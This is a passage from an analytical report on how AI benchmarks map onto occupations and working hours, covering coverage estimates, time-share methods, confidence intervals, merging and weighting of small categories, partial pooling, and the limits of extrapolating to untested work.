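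Mercor finds tasks in a larger share of families than Wang and colleagues do, even though it used fewer benchmarks and a stricter threshold. This is most likely because Mercor limited the number of benchmarks per family and chose them partly for variety. The labelling instructions also differed, and a more generous labeller would produce higher coverage from the same tasks.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) also shows how much the method matters. It maps 452 public benchmarks to the 41 work activities and finds that they cover only 24. In the other study, 43 benchmarks covered 35. One difference is that it assigns whole benchmarks to activities instead of labelling individual tasks. Some of its assignments are also very loose. For "Assisting and Caring for Others", it lists 21 benchmarks, including several versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic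 subjects.

A benchmark can have many test items for an occupation and still cover few of its work activities. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) has 114 items for economists, but they cover only two of the ten work activities it treats as relevant to the occupation.

The threshold of five prompts is also a judgement call. It avoids counting a statement because of one stray label, but it treats four prompts as no coverage and 500 the same as five. It doesn't require variety, so five versions of one spreadsheet exercise would pass. The threshold is also harder to reach because Mercor can label only the public prompts for most benchmarks, and many makers keep most of their tasks private to prevent developers from training on them. GDPval's five public tasks per occupation could meet the threshold for a task statement on their own only if all five matched it.

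Mercor can also label the private prompts in its own APEX benchmarks, so these benchmarks have a better chance of reaching five. It compared the model's labels with human experts' labels only for these benchmarks, and it is uncertain how well that check applies to benchmarks about other kinds of work.

### Where the working-hours figure comes from

Working hours are arguably the most meaningful of the four units, because a statement that fills half of a common job should count for more than one that a few people do once a year. They are also the hardest to measure. The calculation in effect multiplies the number of workers in each occupation by the share of their time spent on covered statements. A million people who spend 30% of their time on such statements contribute as many covered hours as 300,000 people who spend all of theirs.

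Mercor took the time shares from *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which estimated them for 876 occupations. The researchers estimated separately how often a worker does a task and how long it takes each time. They took the frequencies from O*NET's surveys of workers and converted them into times per day. "Hourly or more" became seven times a day, "several times daily" became two, and weekly or yearly tasks became small fractions.

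No public dataset gives the durations. When the researchers asked a language model for them directly, the totals exceeded the time people actually work. They therefore asked GPT-5.2 the easier question of which of two tasks takes longer to do once. They discarded comparisons that the model marked as too close or uncertain, and used the rest to rank all the tasks in each occupation from shortest to longest.

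A linear program, a standard method for finding the best numbers that satisfy certain constraints, then turned the ranking into hours. If *f* is how many times a day a worker does a task and *w* is how long it takes each time, the products *f* × *w* for all tasks must add up to seven hours. The eighth hour of the working day is for breaks and activities that O*NET doesn't list. A task that ranks as longer must also have a longer duration.

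Suppose that in a seven-hour day a lawyer takes client calls twice and drafts documents once, and drafting ranks as longer. One-hour calls and five hours of drafting fit these rules, since 2 × 1 + 5 = 7, but so do half-hour calls and six hours of drafting. To choose one answer, the program maximises the gap between the longest and shortest task. It also requires a minimum difference between tasks next to each other in the ranking, which leaves much less freedom when an occupation has 20 tasks instead of two. The most different alternatives the researchers found were on average 1.5 hours away from the published solution. For 64% of occupations, no answer satisfied every constraint, so the researchers had to drop some of the ranking rules.

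Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their task rankings with those of 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, agreement ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. For lawyers it was 0.58, a little below the average agreement of 0.67 between individual lawyers and their group. These results support the order of the tasks reasonably well, but the workers didn't report how many hours they spend on each. All five occupations are mainly office jobs, from software developers to secretaries, while many of the uncovered hours are probably in physical work.

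Even rough estimates of how much time tasks take can correct serious distortions. The tasks that language models could help massage therapists with, such as keeping treatment records, make up 44% of the occupation's task list under a common weighting but only 16% of estimated working time. Accounting for time raises benchmark coverage, from 4.9% of statements in the full task list to about 10% of hours. This suggests that benchmarks tend to cover tasks that take more time, tasks in occupations that employ more people, or both.

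The 10% depends on one model's labels, another model's rankings and a cut-off of five prompts, and the errors could compound. A change from 10% to 12% in a later edition of the map would therefore be weak evidence that coverage had grown. Mercor rightly says that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with "little or no coverage", which allows for some testing below the threshold.

### Which jobs benchmarks reach first

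Mercor also estimates that, among task statements earlier researchers had given the same AI exposure label, benchmarks are more likely to cover those in occupations with larger wage bills. This is consistent with the contrast between lawyers, whose tasks are well tested, and legal secretaries, whose tasks are barely tested. Mercor concludes that the AI community is concentrating on the largest labour markets first and neglecting many smaller, middle-income office jobs.

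This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that benchmark effort follows convenience more than economic value, because the two studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted all the labels, so thousands of programming tasks dominate their results. Mercor limited the number of software benchmarks and checked only whether each statement had reached five prompts, so prompts beyond the fifth don't increase measured coverage.

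Mercor's selection rules may also have produced part of the pattern. Mercor preferred benchmarks with economically valuable tasks, and some of these, including GDPval, cover occupations chosen by wage bill. The labelling model could contribute too if it is more likely to match legal documents to lawyers than to legal secretaries. The regression can't separate these explanations from a deliberate focus on large labour markets.

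The choice of benchmarks also affects the overall totals. Mercor calls its results provisional and acknowledges that an incomplete list of benchmarks understates coverage by an amount that is hard to bound. The limit on benchmarks per family lowers the figures for heavily tested fields such as software. Leaving out saturated benchmarks, on which leading systems already score near the top, may remove tasks that AI does well. A statement with no coverage on the map may therefore describe work that nobody has tested, or work that an excluded benchmark tested years ago.

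Mercor has a commercial interest in the result. Its sales page, *Off-the-shelf data*, offers AI developers ready-made sets of expert-written tasks to license, and lists more than 50,000 tasks in over 30 fields. A map that shows most American work to be untested also helps to sell test and training data, and most of the acknowledged biases lower the measured coverage, which suits Mercor. The 90% figure therefore deserves close scrutiny, but Mercor's interest is hardly a reason to dismiss it. Academic researchers with no such product found the same concentration in computing, and even doubling the covered hours would leave about 80% of working time with little or no testing.

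### Maps built on other lists

Sun and colleagues compared earlier benchmarks with the 55 subdomains of Agents' Last Exam. They used a classifier, with help from a language model, to match the subjects, applications or occupations that each benchmark lists to subdomains. Sixteen major benchmarks together covered 42 of the 55 subdomains, or 76%.

That is close to the 73% of job families on Mercor's map, but the denominators are very different. The 55 subdomains exclude work that isn't meaningfully digital, which is where most of Mercor's empty occupations are. Benchmarks are also classified by subject matter, regardless of whether an AI system has to do any work, so MMLU covers 26 subdomains, more than GDPval with 16 or the Remote Labor Index with 14. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55, but its makers wrote the list and then collected tasks to fill it.

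GDPval appears in several of these comparisons, so it shows how the choice of unit affects measured coverage. Wang and colleagues count 11 of 23 job families (48%) as covered, and Sun and colleagues count 16 of 55 subdomains (29%). Its 44 occupations are about 5% of the 923 for which O*NET has data.

Full coverage is easy to achieve when occupations are grouped broadly enough. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) has more than 10,000 tasks across 200 software applications, chosen so that each of the 22 civilian job families has some software of its own. It is fair to say that it covers every major occupation group. For construction, though, it tests the use of the industry's software, which is a small part of most construction jobs.

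### Do software skills make up for missing occupations?

A defender of current benchmarks could argue that counting occupations understates how much of the labour market they cover. People in hundreds of jobs use spreadsheets, search for information and write reports, and an AI system that can program could automate many tasks outside the software industry. Results on a thousand programming tasks might therefore be better evidence of AI's usefulness to an accountant than the tasks' labels suggest. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that better software engineering could speed up other kinds of work.

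Aggarwal and colleagues estimate how much economic activity depends on a given software application. They multiply each occupation's estimated contribution to GDP by the share of its work that involves computers, the share of that computer work done with the relevant type of software, and the application's share within that type. They then add up the results across occupations. A spreadsheet program's total includes work by accountants, managers and many others, so a good test of spreadsheet work is relevant to all of them. The principle is sound, but the totals are rough because the last two shares are a language model's estimates.

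*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) also builds a small set of tasks around skills that 287 computer-using occupations share, because testing thousands of tasks would have cost too much. It then checks which of each occupation's duties those tasks represent, which is more careful than assuming that a shared skill covers the whole job.

The reply works best for routine computer work and less well where a job depends on specialised knowledge or on other people. "Analyzing data" may describe both an actuary's work and a biologist's, but a large part of either job is knowing which analysis is appropriate. Sun and colleagues found direct evidence of this problem when they classified the failures of one AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, a model since superseded. In about three-quarters of the failures, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, which they attribute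 mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. It often wrote an improvised script where a professional would have used the field's own software. The agent could evidently program, so a programming benchmark would probably have been little help in predicting these failures.

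## What happens to results when small occupational categories are merged?

A benchmark that divides work into many categories has few tasks in each. GDPval's public set has five tasks for each of its 44 occupations. Snorkel AI helped fund Agents' Last Exam, and its results page, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, lists 122 public tasks for 55 subdomains, or about 2.2 each. With so few tasks, a single pass or failure can move a category's score by 20 points or more. Researchers therefore often merge small categories and report one score for the group. The merged score is steadier, but it describes the group rather than any one category, and it can depend as much on how the categories were merged as on the AI system.

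### How much five tasks can show

Suppose an AI system passes three of the five tasks for an occupation. It scores 60%, but those five tasks are only a sample of the work that the benchmark makers could have picked, and another five might have given 20% or 100%. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, and the Wilson interval is a common choice for small numbers of passes and failures. If *n* is the number of tasks, *p* is the share passed and *z* is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the two ends of the interval are:

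( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

If a system passes three of an occupation's five public GDPval tasks, the plausible range for its true pass rate is about 23% to 88%, so it might fail most work of this kind or pass nearly all of it. A score of 60% on all 30 of the occupation's tasks would narrow the range to between 42% and 75%. Five merged occupations have 25 public tasks in total, and a score of 60% on those gives a range of 41% to 77%. Merging therefore narrows the range almost as much as writing 25 more tasks for a single occupation would, and it requires no new tasks.

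Even these ranges are probably too narrow. The formula treats the tasks as random draws from an occupation's work, but experts choose them and may choose similar ones. Grading the same tasks repeatedly doesn't solve this. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every public GDPval task and had three experts judge each output, which makes 45 judgements per model for each occupation. The repetition evens out lucky runs and disagreements between graders, but all 45 judgements concern the same five tasks.

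On the leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam v1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9%, and two other models follow with 43.4%. That is 56 of 122 tasks passed, against 53. The uncertainty interval for the leading score runs from 37% to 55%. All the systems attempted the same tasks, so a direct comparison is more precise than that interval suggests, but a three-task lead is still weak evidence that the leader is better.

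The scores for single industries would be far less certain. Snorkel AI counts 19 tasks each in business and finance, in computing and mathematics, and in health and medicine, but only two in law and one in the social sciences. A system that passed one of the two legal tasks would score 50%, with an interval from about 9% to 91%.

Writing more tasks would make small categories larger, but it would take more time and money. An expert needed more than an hour on average to grade one GDPval comparison, and Sun and colleagues estimate that running a leading agent once on one of their tasks costs $3 to $10. It takes about 20 tasks to estimate a pass rate near 50% to within 20 points either way, and about 92 to estimate it to within 10 points. GDPval would need more than 4,000 tasks to have 92 for each of its 44 occupations, and its full set is a third of that size.

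### How weights change a merged score

In an invented example, two categories are merged. Category A has 100,000 workers, and the system passes 28 of its 40 tasks, or 70%. Category B has 900,000 workers, and the system passes one of its five tasks, or 20%. The merged score depends on the weight each category gets.

| Weight by | Weight of A | Weight of B | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 89% | 11% | 64% |
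| Category (equal weights) | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Number of workers | 10% | 90% | 25% |

Adding up the results gives 29 passes in 45 tasks, or 64%. Weighting by workers gives 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20%, or 25%. Both are correct. The 64% is the chance that the system passes a task picked at random from this benchmark, while the 25% is the average pass rate for the category of a worker picked at random. Anyone interested in the labour market will usually want the second figure, but will get the first if they add up the results without weighting them.

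If the benchmark makers write 35 more tasks for B, both categories will have 40. If the system still passes 20% of B's tasks, it will pass 8 of 40 in B and 36 of 80 overall. The task-weighted score will fall from 64% to 45%, even though the system's abilities haven't changed. Adding tasks to A instead would have raised the score just as misleadingly. Comparing two editions of a benchmark therefore requires using the same weights in both.

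Weighting by workers also has a drawback, because it puts most of the weight on the category with the least evidence, and better weights can't make up for missing tasks. With one pass in five tasks, that category's interval runs from about 4% to 62%. Even if A's 70% were exact, the worker-weighted score could be anywhere between 10% and 63%.

In GDPval's sector results, an occupation's share of the tasks can differ widely from its share of the wages. Each of the four retail occupations has five public tasks, so general and operations managers and private detectives each account for a quarter of the retail tasks. But the managers earn 82% of the four occupations' combined wages, and the detectives earn 0.4%. In healthcare, registered nurses account for a fifth of the tasks and earn 55% of the wages. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the strongest models nearly match human experts in retail.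 If the sector score is a plain average across tasks, as seems likely, an improvement on the detectives' tasks would raise it as much as an equal improvement on the managers' tasks.

### When merging can change which system leads

Suppose a second system, Y, takes the same invented test and passes 24 of 40 tasks in A (60%) and two of five in B (40%). The first system, X, passed 70% in A and 20% in B. X leads 64% to 58% when the results are weighted by tasks, but Y leads 42% to 25% when they are weighted by workers.

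The lead in a merged score is the weighted average of the leads in the separate categories. X is 10 points ahead of Y in A and 20 points behind in B, so the two systems tie when A has exactly two-thirds of the weight. X leads if A has more weight than that, and Y leads if A has less. If X were ahead in every category, however many there were, it would lead under any weights, because an average of positive numbers is positive. A reader who can see the separate scores can therefore tell whether the weights could change the ranking.

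This guarantee requires both systems to face the same mix of tasks. Suppose system X passes 14 of 20 tasks in category A and 4 of 20 in category B, while system Y passes 26 of 40 in A and 1 of 10 in B. X does better in both categories, with 70% against 65% in A and 20% against 10% in B. But Y passes 27 of 50 tasks overall (54%), while X passes 18 of 40 (45%). Y looks better only because most of its tasks came from the easier category. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It could arise in a benchmark if one system crashed on certain file types and the evaluators left those runs out.

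Sun and colleagues test some agents that work only through typed commands and can't operate a graphical desktop. They score these agents on the 105 tasks that run on Linux. To allow a comparison on the same tasks, they also report separate scores on those 105 tasks for two agents that can use a desktop.

In the researchers' main results, the agent Codex passed 24.0% of all the public tasks, and an agent they built passed 23.0% using the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. On the 55 tasks that include one from each subdomain, the researchers' agent led by 23.6% to 22.7%. Giving every subdomain equal weight therefore reverses the ranking, but the gap on the 55 tasks is only about half a task, so neither ranking is secure.

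Reweighting can also leave a ranking unchanged. In *ORQA*, Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) tested 15 models on 480 questions about the professional knowledge of 116 occupations. A language model wrote the questions, each with six possible answers, from short passages in documents by regulators, licensing bodies and professional associations. Automated checks removed questions that were ambiguous or that three smaller models could all answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 62.4% right, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 60.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 58.7%. Weighting occupations by wage bill raised these scores to 66.8%, 64.2% and 63.4%.

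Weighting the score by wages is a weaker test of robustness than it looks. Krishnan and colleagues had already divided the questions among job families roughly in proportion to each family's wage bill, so the unweighted score partly reflected wages, and adding wage weights is unlikely to change the ranking.

### Groups too small to interpret

ORQA scores for single occupations are more extreme than the overall scores. GPT-5.4 got nothing right for actuaries, sheet metal workers or fish and game wardens, and only 11% for flight attendants. A score of 11% is one correct answer in nine, which would fit three questions asked three times each. One flight attendant question is about boarding pay in the collective agreement of a single airline, GoJet, and a model could miss it despite knowing a great deal about the job.

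Krishnan and colleagues aimed for at least three questions per occupation and reached that number in 106 of the 116. That is a low minimum, because the Wilson interval for zero correct answers out of three runs from 0% to 56%. If the zero scores come from three questions each, a model that knew half of the material could easily have produced them.

Merging occupations into job families helps some groups much more than others. Healthcare practitioners have 52 questions across 13 occupations, and the leading models answer 78% to 80% of them correctly. Food preparation has only one question, and farming, fishing and forestry has only one occupation. The researchers left both families off their chart and asked readers to treat results for sparse groups as provisional. They were right to do both, and the warning also applies to families with two or three occupations, whose results are hardly more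 reliable.

The study estimates the uncertainty in its overall scores with a cluster bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws 116 occupations at random from the 116 tested, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on which occupations were included. Drawing whole occupations is better than drawing single questions, since questions about the same job tend to be similar. But the method can't measure uncertainty for a family with only one occupation, because every draw would contain that same occupation and the apparent uncertainty would be zero.

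### Combining task lists and averaging scores

Much merging happens before researchers test any AI system, when they fit detailed O*NET occupations into the broader codes used in employment surveys. They can combine the occupations' task lists into one list and score that, or score each occupation separately and average the scores.

The two methods can give very different results. In an invented example, occupations P and Q share a code, and P employs 90% of the workers. AI could do eight of P's 10 tasks and six of Q's 30.

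| Method | Calculation | Share of tasks AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Union of the lists | 14 of 40 tasks | 35% |
| Plain average | (80% + 20%) ÷ 2 | 50% |
| Average weighted by workers | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% | 74% |

The union gives Q more influence because its task list is longer, even though few people do that job and O*NET divides some work more finely than other work. The worker-weighted average usually describes a workforce better, but it requires a count of workers in each occupation, and the employer survey often doesn't separately count occupations that share a code.

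*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses both methods for this reason. It scores occupations by how far people's conversations with Microsoft's Copilot match the work involved. O*NET describes tour guides and travel guides separately, but the two share an SOC code, so the paper takes the union of their tasks and work activities. To convert the finished scores to the broader codes of the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, it takes an average weighted by employment. In the rarer case where one SOC code corresponds to several survey codes, it copies the score to each, which makes a single measurement look like several.

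Some categories can't be scored under any of these rules. Tomlinson and colleagues drop 74 SOC codes for which O*NET has no task data, along with military occupations and fishing and hunting workers. The remaining 785 codes cover 149.8 million of the 151.9 million workers in the employer survey, so few workers are excluded, and most of those are in residual categories.

GDPval also left out the "All Other" groups when selecting occupations. Another 12 occupations in the wage data had no task list because O*NET splits them into narrower jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues combined the task lists of all the narrower jobs that had one. For example, clinical laboratory technologists and technicians received the tasks of six narrower jobs.

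When GDPval merges narrower jobs into one occupation, it counts a task once for each job that includes it. Special education teachers in kindergartens and elementary schools have 43 different tasks between them, and 17 appear on both lists, so the combined list has 60 entries. A task on one list has a weight of 1/60, or 1.7%, and a task on both has 2/60, or 3.3%. (The paper prints the decimal forms of these weights ten times too small.) Shared tasks get 57% of the total weight, compared with 40% if each task counted once. This makes sense if shared tasks are the core of the job, but it ignores how many people teach at each level. The choice could affect whether an occupation passed GDPval's test of being at least 60% digital.

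Agents' Last Exam merges occupations by judgement instead of by formula, and Sun and colleagues let one occupation belong to several subdomains. This suits people who want to collect realistic projects, but it makes the results hard to weight by employment. A researcher would have to decide how to divide an occupation's workers among its subdomains or count them more than once.

Merging also lets researchers follow occupations over time. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) score 879 O*NET occupations and map the scores to 513 census codes to study employment. For comparisons from 2017 to 2026, they use 473 harmonised codes because the census classification changed in 2020. Twenty-two of the 473 have no score, but these contain less than 1% of workers.

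Their data also suggest how much detail a further merger into job families would remove. About three-quarters of the variation in how much occupations' exposure rose, weighted by employment, lies between the 22 civilian job families. The other quarter lies within them, and a table by family would lose it. This is a fairly good result for merging, at least for exposure scores. Benchmark scores may behave differently, since a system's success can depend on task details that a general exposure rating ignores.

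### How a merged label can hide untested work

GDPval treats "Buyers and Purchasing Agents" as one of its 44 occupations, but O*NET divides it into three: buyers of farm products, wholesale and retail buyers of other goods, and other purchasing agents. The benchmark has five public tasks for all three together. Patwardhan and colleagues assigned the category to manufacturing and required experts to have experience in both the occupation and the sector, so the tasks probably lean towards buying parts and materials for factories. Someone who matched GDPval to O*NET by occupation label could mark grain buyers and fashion buyers as covered even if no task came from either job.

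The exposure score for a merged category can depend mainly on the tasks of only some of its workers. In the study by Dominski and colleagues, the category with the fourth-largest rise in exposure is "Miscellaneous office and administrative support workers, including desktop publishers". Its score rose by 58.5 points out of 100 between the era before generative AI and the arrival of AI agents, slightly more than the score for software developers. The category has 578,000 workers, but O*NET has no task statements for office workers in the "All Other" group, so the score is probably based mainly on desktop publishers, who work almost entirely on computers. It is therefore weak evidence about the other workers, though they may be just as exposed.

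Merging categories further in Agents' Last Exam could hide poor performance in law. If Snorkel AI combined its two legal tasks with the 19 in business and finance, a system could fail both legal tasks and still score 90% in "business, finance and law". Even the separate law label suggests broader coverage than the tasks provide. In one of the two, the system calculates legal fees from a billing register, which is very different from advising a client or drafting a contract.

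Broad labels also inflate coverage figures, but the risk is greater with a merged score because readers can take a high score to mean that AI does the work under that label well. From a coverage figure, they can conclude at most that somebody tested the work.

### When merging is worth it

Merging small categories is still defensible. A chart with 44 bars, each with an interval 60 points wide, would mostly show noise, and many readers would mistake the tallest bar for a real finding. Nine sectors with about 25 tasks each are easier to read and less likely to mislead in that way. Survey publishers also merge categories to protect privacy, as the Census Bureau does in its public files.

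Merging works best when the categories are alike in whatever the score measures. If a system passes about half the tasks in each of two occupations, the merged score describes both, and the extra tasks make it more precise. In the invented example, the pass rates were 70% and 20%, and a merged score of 45% describes neither occupation. Small categories rarely have enough tasks to show whether they are alike, so researchers must rely partly on knowledge of the work. They should decide what to merge before they see the scores, or they may choose the groups that give the most convenient result.

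Readers can undo much of the harm from merging if a benchmark publishes its merging rules and the number of tasks in each original category. Patwardhan and colleagues document their rules well, listing how they handled each of the 12 split occupations. Snorkel AI publishes the number of tasks in each industry. If a benchmark also publishes the number of passes in each category, readers can choose their own weights. A merged score should also come with its weights, because "average across occupations" could mean any of the three rows in the first table.

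A minimum category size is another simple safeguard. Dominski and colleagues compare their exposure scores with a survey of AI use at work only for occupations with at least 20 respondents, which leaves 143 occupations in the survey. For pass rates, a minimum of 20 tasks would still leave an interval of about 20 points either way, but it would rule out the most extreme cases. Categories below the minimum should stay in the table with their task counts and no score. If they are left out, as Agents' Last Exam omits transport from its chart of scores by domain, readers may forget that hardly anyone has tested that work.

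### Grouping tasks by work activity

Merged categories can follow activities instead of occupations, as Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) show in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*. They used software to cluster O*NET task statements with similar content, and people then reviewed the clusters. This produced 18 activities that recur across occupations, including analysis, which turns evidence into supported conclusions, and record-keeping, which sets up, updates or retrieves official records.

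A record-keeping group might combine tasks from nurses, court clerks and legal secretaries. It would have more tasks than any of those occupations alone, and its label would describe what the system did instead of naming a profession. Hua and colleagues object to benchmarks that are named after a whole profession but sample only a small part of its work.

Grouping GDPval's 220 public tasks by work activity instead of occupation puts more tasks in each group. The tasks involve 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities, an older and more detailed list than the 18. That averages more than eight tasks per activity, compared with five per occupation. The true average is higher because most tasks involve several activities, but this also makes the groups overlap. One badly designed task could lower the scores of three activities at once, and a reader might mistake this for three separate weaknesses.

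Tasks with the same activity label can also differ. Hua and colleagues point out that compiling a table of figures from several reports could be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit. They want benchmark makers to describe the setting, the required product and what the grader checks, as well as the activity. Without these details, merging tasks by activity could combine unlike tasks, as merging by occupation can.

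Grading is the most serious of these problems. One task in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, requires the system to write a script that uploads a list of users, and Hua and colleagues classify this partly as record-keeping. Six tests check, for example, that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file's contents with the original list. Among the 25 public tasks of the same type, they found 13 in which a system could alter the source data and still pass. A merged record-keeping score that included these tasks would count passes for records whose contents had not been checked.

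### Partial pooling

Statisticians have a compromise between reporting a noisy score for each category and merging them all. Partial pooling keeps the categories separate but moves each score towards the overall average, and it moves the scores with the fewest tasks furthest. This movement is called shrinkage. A simple formula is:

estimate = ( *n* × category's score + *k* × overall average ) ÷ ( *n* + *k* )

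Here *n* is the number of tasks in the category, and *k* sets how strongly the category's score is pulled toward the system's overall average. The effect is the same as adding *k* imaginary tasks to each category, on which the system performs at that average. The best value of *k* is the variance of a single task's result within a category, divided by the variance of the true pass rates between categories. As categories become more alike, *k* grows, and the result moves from each category keeping most of its own score toward a full merger.

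Suppose the two invented categories belong to a benchmark with many categories and an overall average pass rate of 50%, and *k* is 10. A *k* of 10 would be about right if true pass rates typically differed from the average by 16 points. For B, with one pass in five, the estimate is (5 × 20% + 10 × 50%) ÷ 15, or 40%. For A, with 28 passes in 40, it is (40 × 70% + 10 × 50%) ÷ 50, or 66%. B's score doubles because five tasks are weak evidence of a pass rate as low as 20%. A's score falls by only four points because it is based on 40 tasks.

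The adjustment can change a total substantially. Weighted by workers, the two adjusted scores average 43%, compared with 25% before. Most of that increase comes from assuming that B resembles the other categories. This is reasonable if B is one office job among many, but hard to defend if B is mostly negotiation and the rest is mostly spreadsheets. The researcher could use the average of B's own job family instead. The choice of average deserves as much scrutiny as the choice of categories to merge, because it can change the result considerably. If the job family's average were 30%, the same formula would estimate B at 27% instead of 40%.

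Partial pooling can even reverse the order of two systems within a category. Suppose a second system passed two of B's five tasks but averaged only 35% overall. With the same *k*, its estimate for B would be 37%, below the first system's 40%, although it did better on B's tasks. The reversed order may well be the best guess, since one extra pass in five tasks is little evidence against a 15-point gap across the whole benchmark. But readers who see only the adjusted figures can't tell that the second system passed more of B's tasks, so the raw counts should appear beside them.

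For a category with no tasks, *n* is zero, so the formula returns the overall average. This looks like any other estimate in the table, even though it is based on no evidence about that category.

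## What can a benchmark say about occupations and tasks it did not test?

When a category has no tasks, partial pooling assigns it an overall average. A reader who applies a benchmark score to all work makes the same assumption on a much larger scale, since benchmarks cover only a small part of American working hours. Without further assumptions, the score is consistent with almost any level of performance on the untested work.

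### The range that needs no assumptions

Let *c* be the share of work that a benchmark covers, *s* the share of that covered work on which AI succeeds, and *u* its unknown success rate on everything else. Then:

success over all work = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

Nobody has measured *u*, the success rate on untested work, so it could be anything from 0 to 1. The success rate over all work therefore lies between *cs* and *cs* + (1 − *c*). If the benchmark covers 10% of work (*c* = 0.10), roughly Mercor's estimate for working hours, and the success rate on that work is 80% (*s* = 0.80), the success rate over all work could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

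Economists call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range rather than a single number. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, starts from the same decomposition to handle surveys with missing answers. The width of the range is 1 − *c*, so it depends only on how much is missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) reaches the same result for missing ratings and adds that no narrower range is valid without extra information.

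A better AI system therefore moves the range without narrowing it. If the system passed every covered task, the range would be 10% to 100%, still 90 points wide. Adding ten thousand tasks of the kinds already in the benchmark would make the estimate of *s* more precise but wouldn't help estimate *u*. Doubling coverage to 20% would give a range of 16% to 96%, which is still 80 points wide. Benchmarks would have to cover 80% of all work to narrow the range to 20 points.

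The lower bound of 8% assumes that the tested tasks are representative of the work they supposedly cover. A benchmark might test contract drafting with clear client instructions and complete documents, while lawyers spend much of their drafting time on messier contracts. If only half of the covered hours resemble the tested tasks, effective coverage is 5% and the range becomes 4% to 99%. If nobody knows how much of the work resembles them, the range is strictly 0% to 100%. Tomlinson and colleagues raise a related concern. They think benchmarks measure success more thoroughly than their own Copilot data does, but on hand-crafted tasks that may not match what people use AI for.

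Assumptions about the untested work can narrow the range considerably. In the table, *c* is still 0.10 and *s* is still 0.80. The 40% for physical work is invented.

| Assumption about untested work | Success over all work |
|---|---|
| None | 8% to 98% |
| AI does no better on it than on tested work | 8% to 80% |
| 40% of all hours are untested physical work, which a system without a robot can't do | 8% to 58% |
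| AI does equally well on it | 80% |

Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. The assumption in the last row is equivalent to what statisticians call "missing at random", which Manski considers rarely credible unless a properly run experiment determined which data were missing. The assumption in the physical-work row is more attractive because it requires only a fact about the system and an estimate of physical hours, and it narrows the range by 40 points.

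A range of 8% to 98% is useful to readers who would otherwise believe the 80% figure, but some statisticians find such ranges too wide to be worth reporting. Manski recounts that William Cochran, who helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, later judged the resulting error figures too large to be useful. That complaint is reasonable from someone who has to produce a single number.

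### Why untested work is not a random remainder

Benchmark makers favour work that is digital, easy to check and economically large, and they often remove tasks that AI already does well. Extrapolating from 10% of work would be fairly safe if that 10% were chosen at random, but this selection can bias the estimate. If AI scores *s* on the tested share *c* of work and would score *u* on the rest, applying *s* to all work produces an error of (1 − *c*) × (*s* − *u*). The estimate is too high if the tested work is easier for AI than the rest, and too low if it is harder.

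Benchmarks favor digital and checkable work, which probably makes extrapolated estimates too high. Suppose AI succeeds on 80% of the tested tenth of tasks but only 40% of the rest, which include physical work, negotiation and advice with no single right answer. The overall success rate is then 44%, so extrapolating from the tested tasks overestimates it by 36 points. Wang and colleagues describe benchmarks as a main driver of agent development that shapes the tasks developers train on. AI may therefore improve faster at tested work than at similar untested work, which would widen the gap.

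Removing easy tasks has the opposite effect. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a recorded discussion, one speaker recalls that it used to be "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero" and says that makers now have to be cleverer to find tasks models can't already do. A benchmark built this way represents the hard part of the work. If it covers a tenth of the work, and AI succeeds on 30% of that tenth and 60% of the rest, the true figure is 57%, and the extrapolated 30% is 27 points too low. Mercor's map also tends to understate what AI can do, because it leaves out saturated benchmarks.

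Filters within a benchmark can also skew its tasks toward or away from work that AI can already do. JobBench's last quality check favours such work, while ORQA removed questions that smaller models could answer, which favours work that AI can't yet do.

The effect of choosing occupations by their total pay is harder to predict. A lawyer's memo on a point of law may take more expertise than anything a legal secretary does that day. But the memo consists entirely of text, while the secretary may need the firm's calendar, a phone and some knowledge of when each partner prefers to meet, so either job could be harder for a language model.

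For the whole labour market, the focus on digital work in benchmarks probably matters most, because so much of the untested work is physical or in person. A simple extrapolation is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. For untested office work alone, the direction of the error is much less certain.

### The case for extrapolating from shared skills

The best argument for extrapolation is that occupations share skills. If an AI system's success depends on the skill rather than the occupation, a good test of reconciling records as an accountant is also evidence about court clerks, and a modest set of tests could represent a large part of the labour market. The same argument also supports benchmarks that consist mostly of programming.

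*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* applies this idea. The researchers filtered O*NET's task statements down to 2,131 that involve computer use, from 287 occupations. They sorted the skills these tasks require into seven groups and kept five: data analysis, engineering, computation and administration, writing, and design. They estimate that these five affect 71.9% of the tasks in the 287 occupations. This probably means 71.9% of the 2,131 statements, which would be about 1,530 statements, or 8% of all those in O*NET.

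Sixteen benchmark tasks represent the five skills. Fourteen come from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, and the researchers added two, a quarterly financial report and a company web page. By their count, the tasks cover occupations that account for 70% to 95% of the employment that uses each skill.

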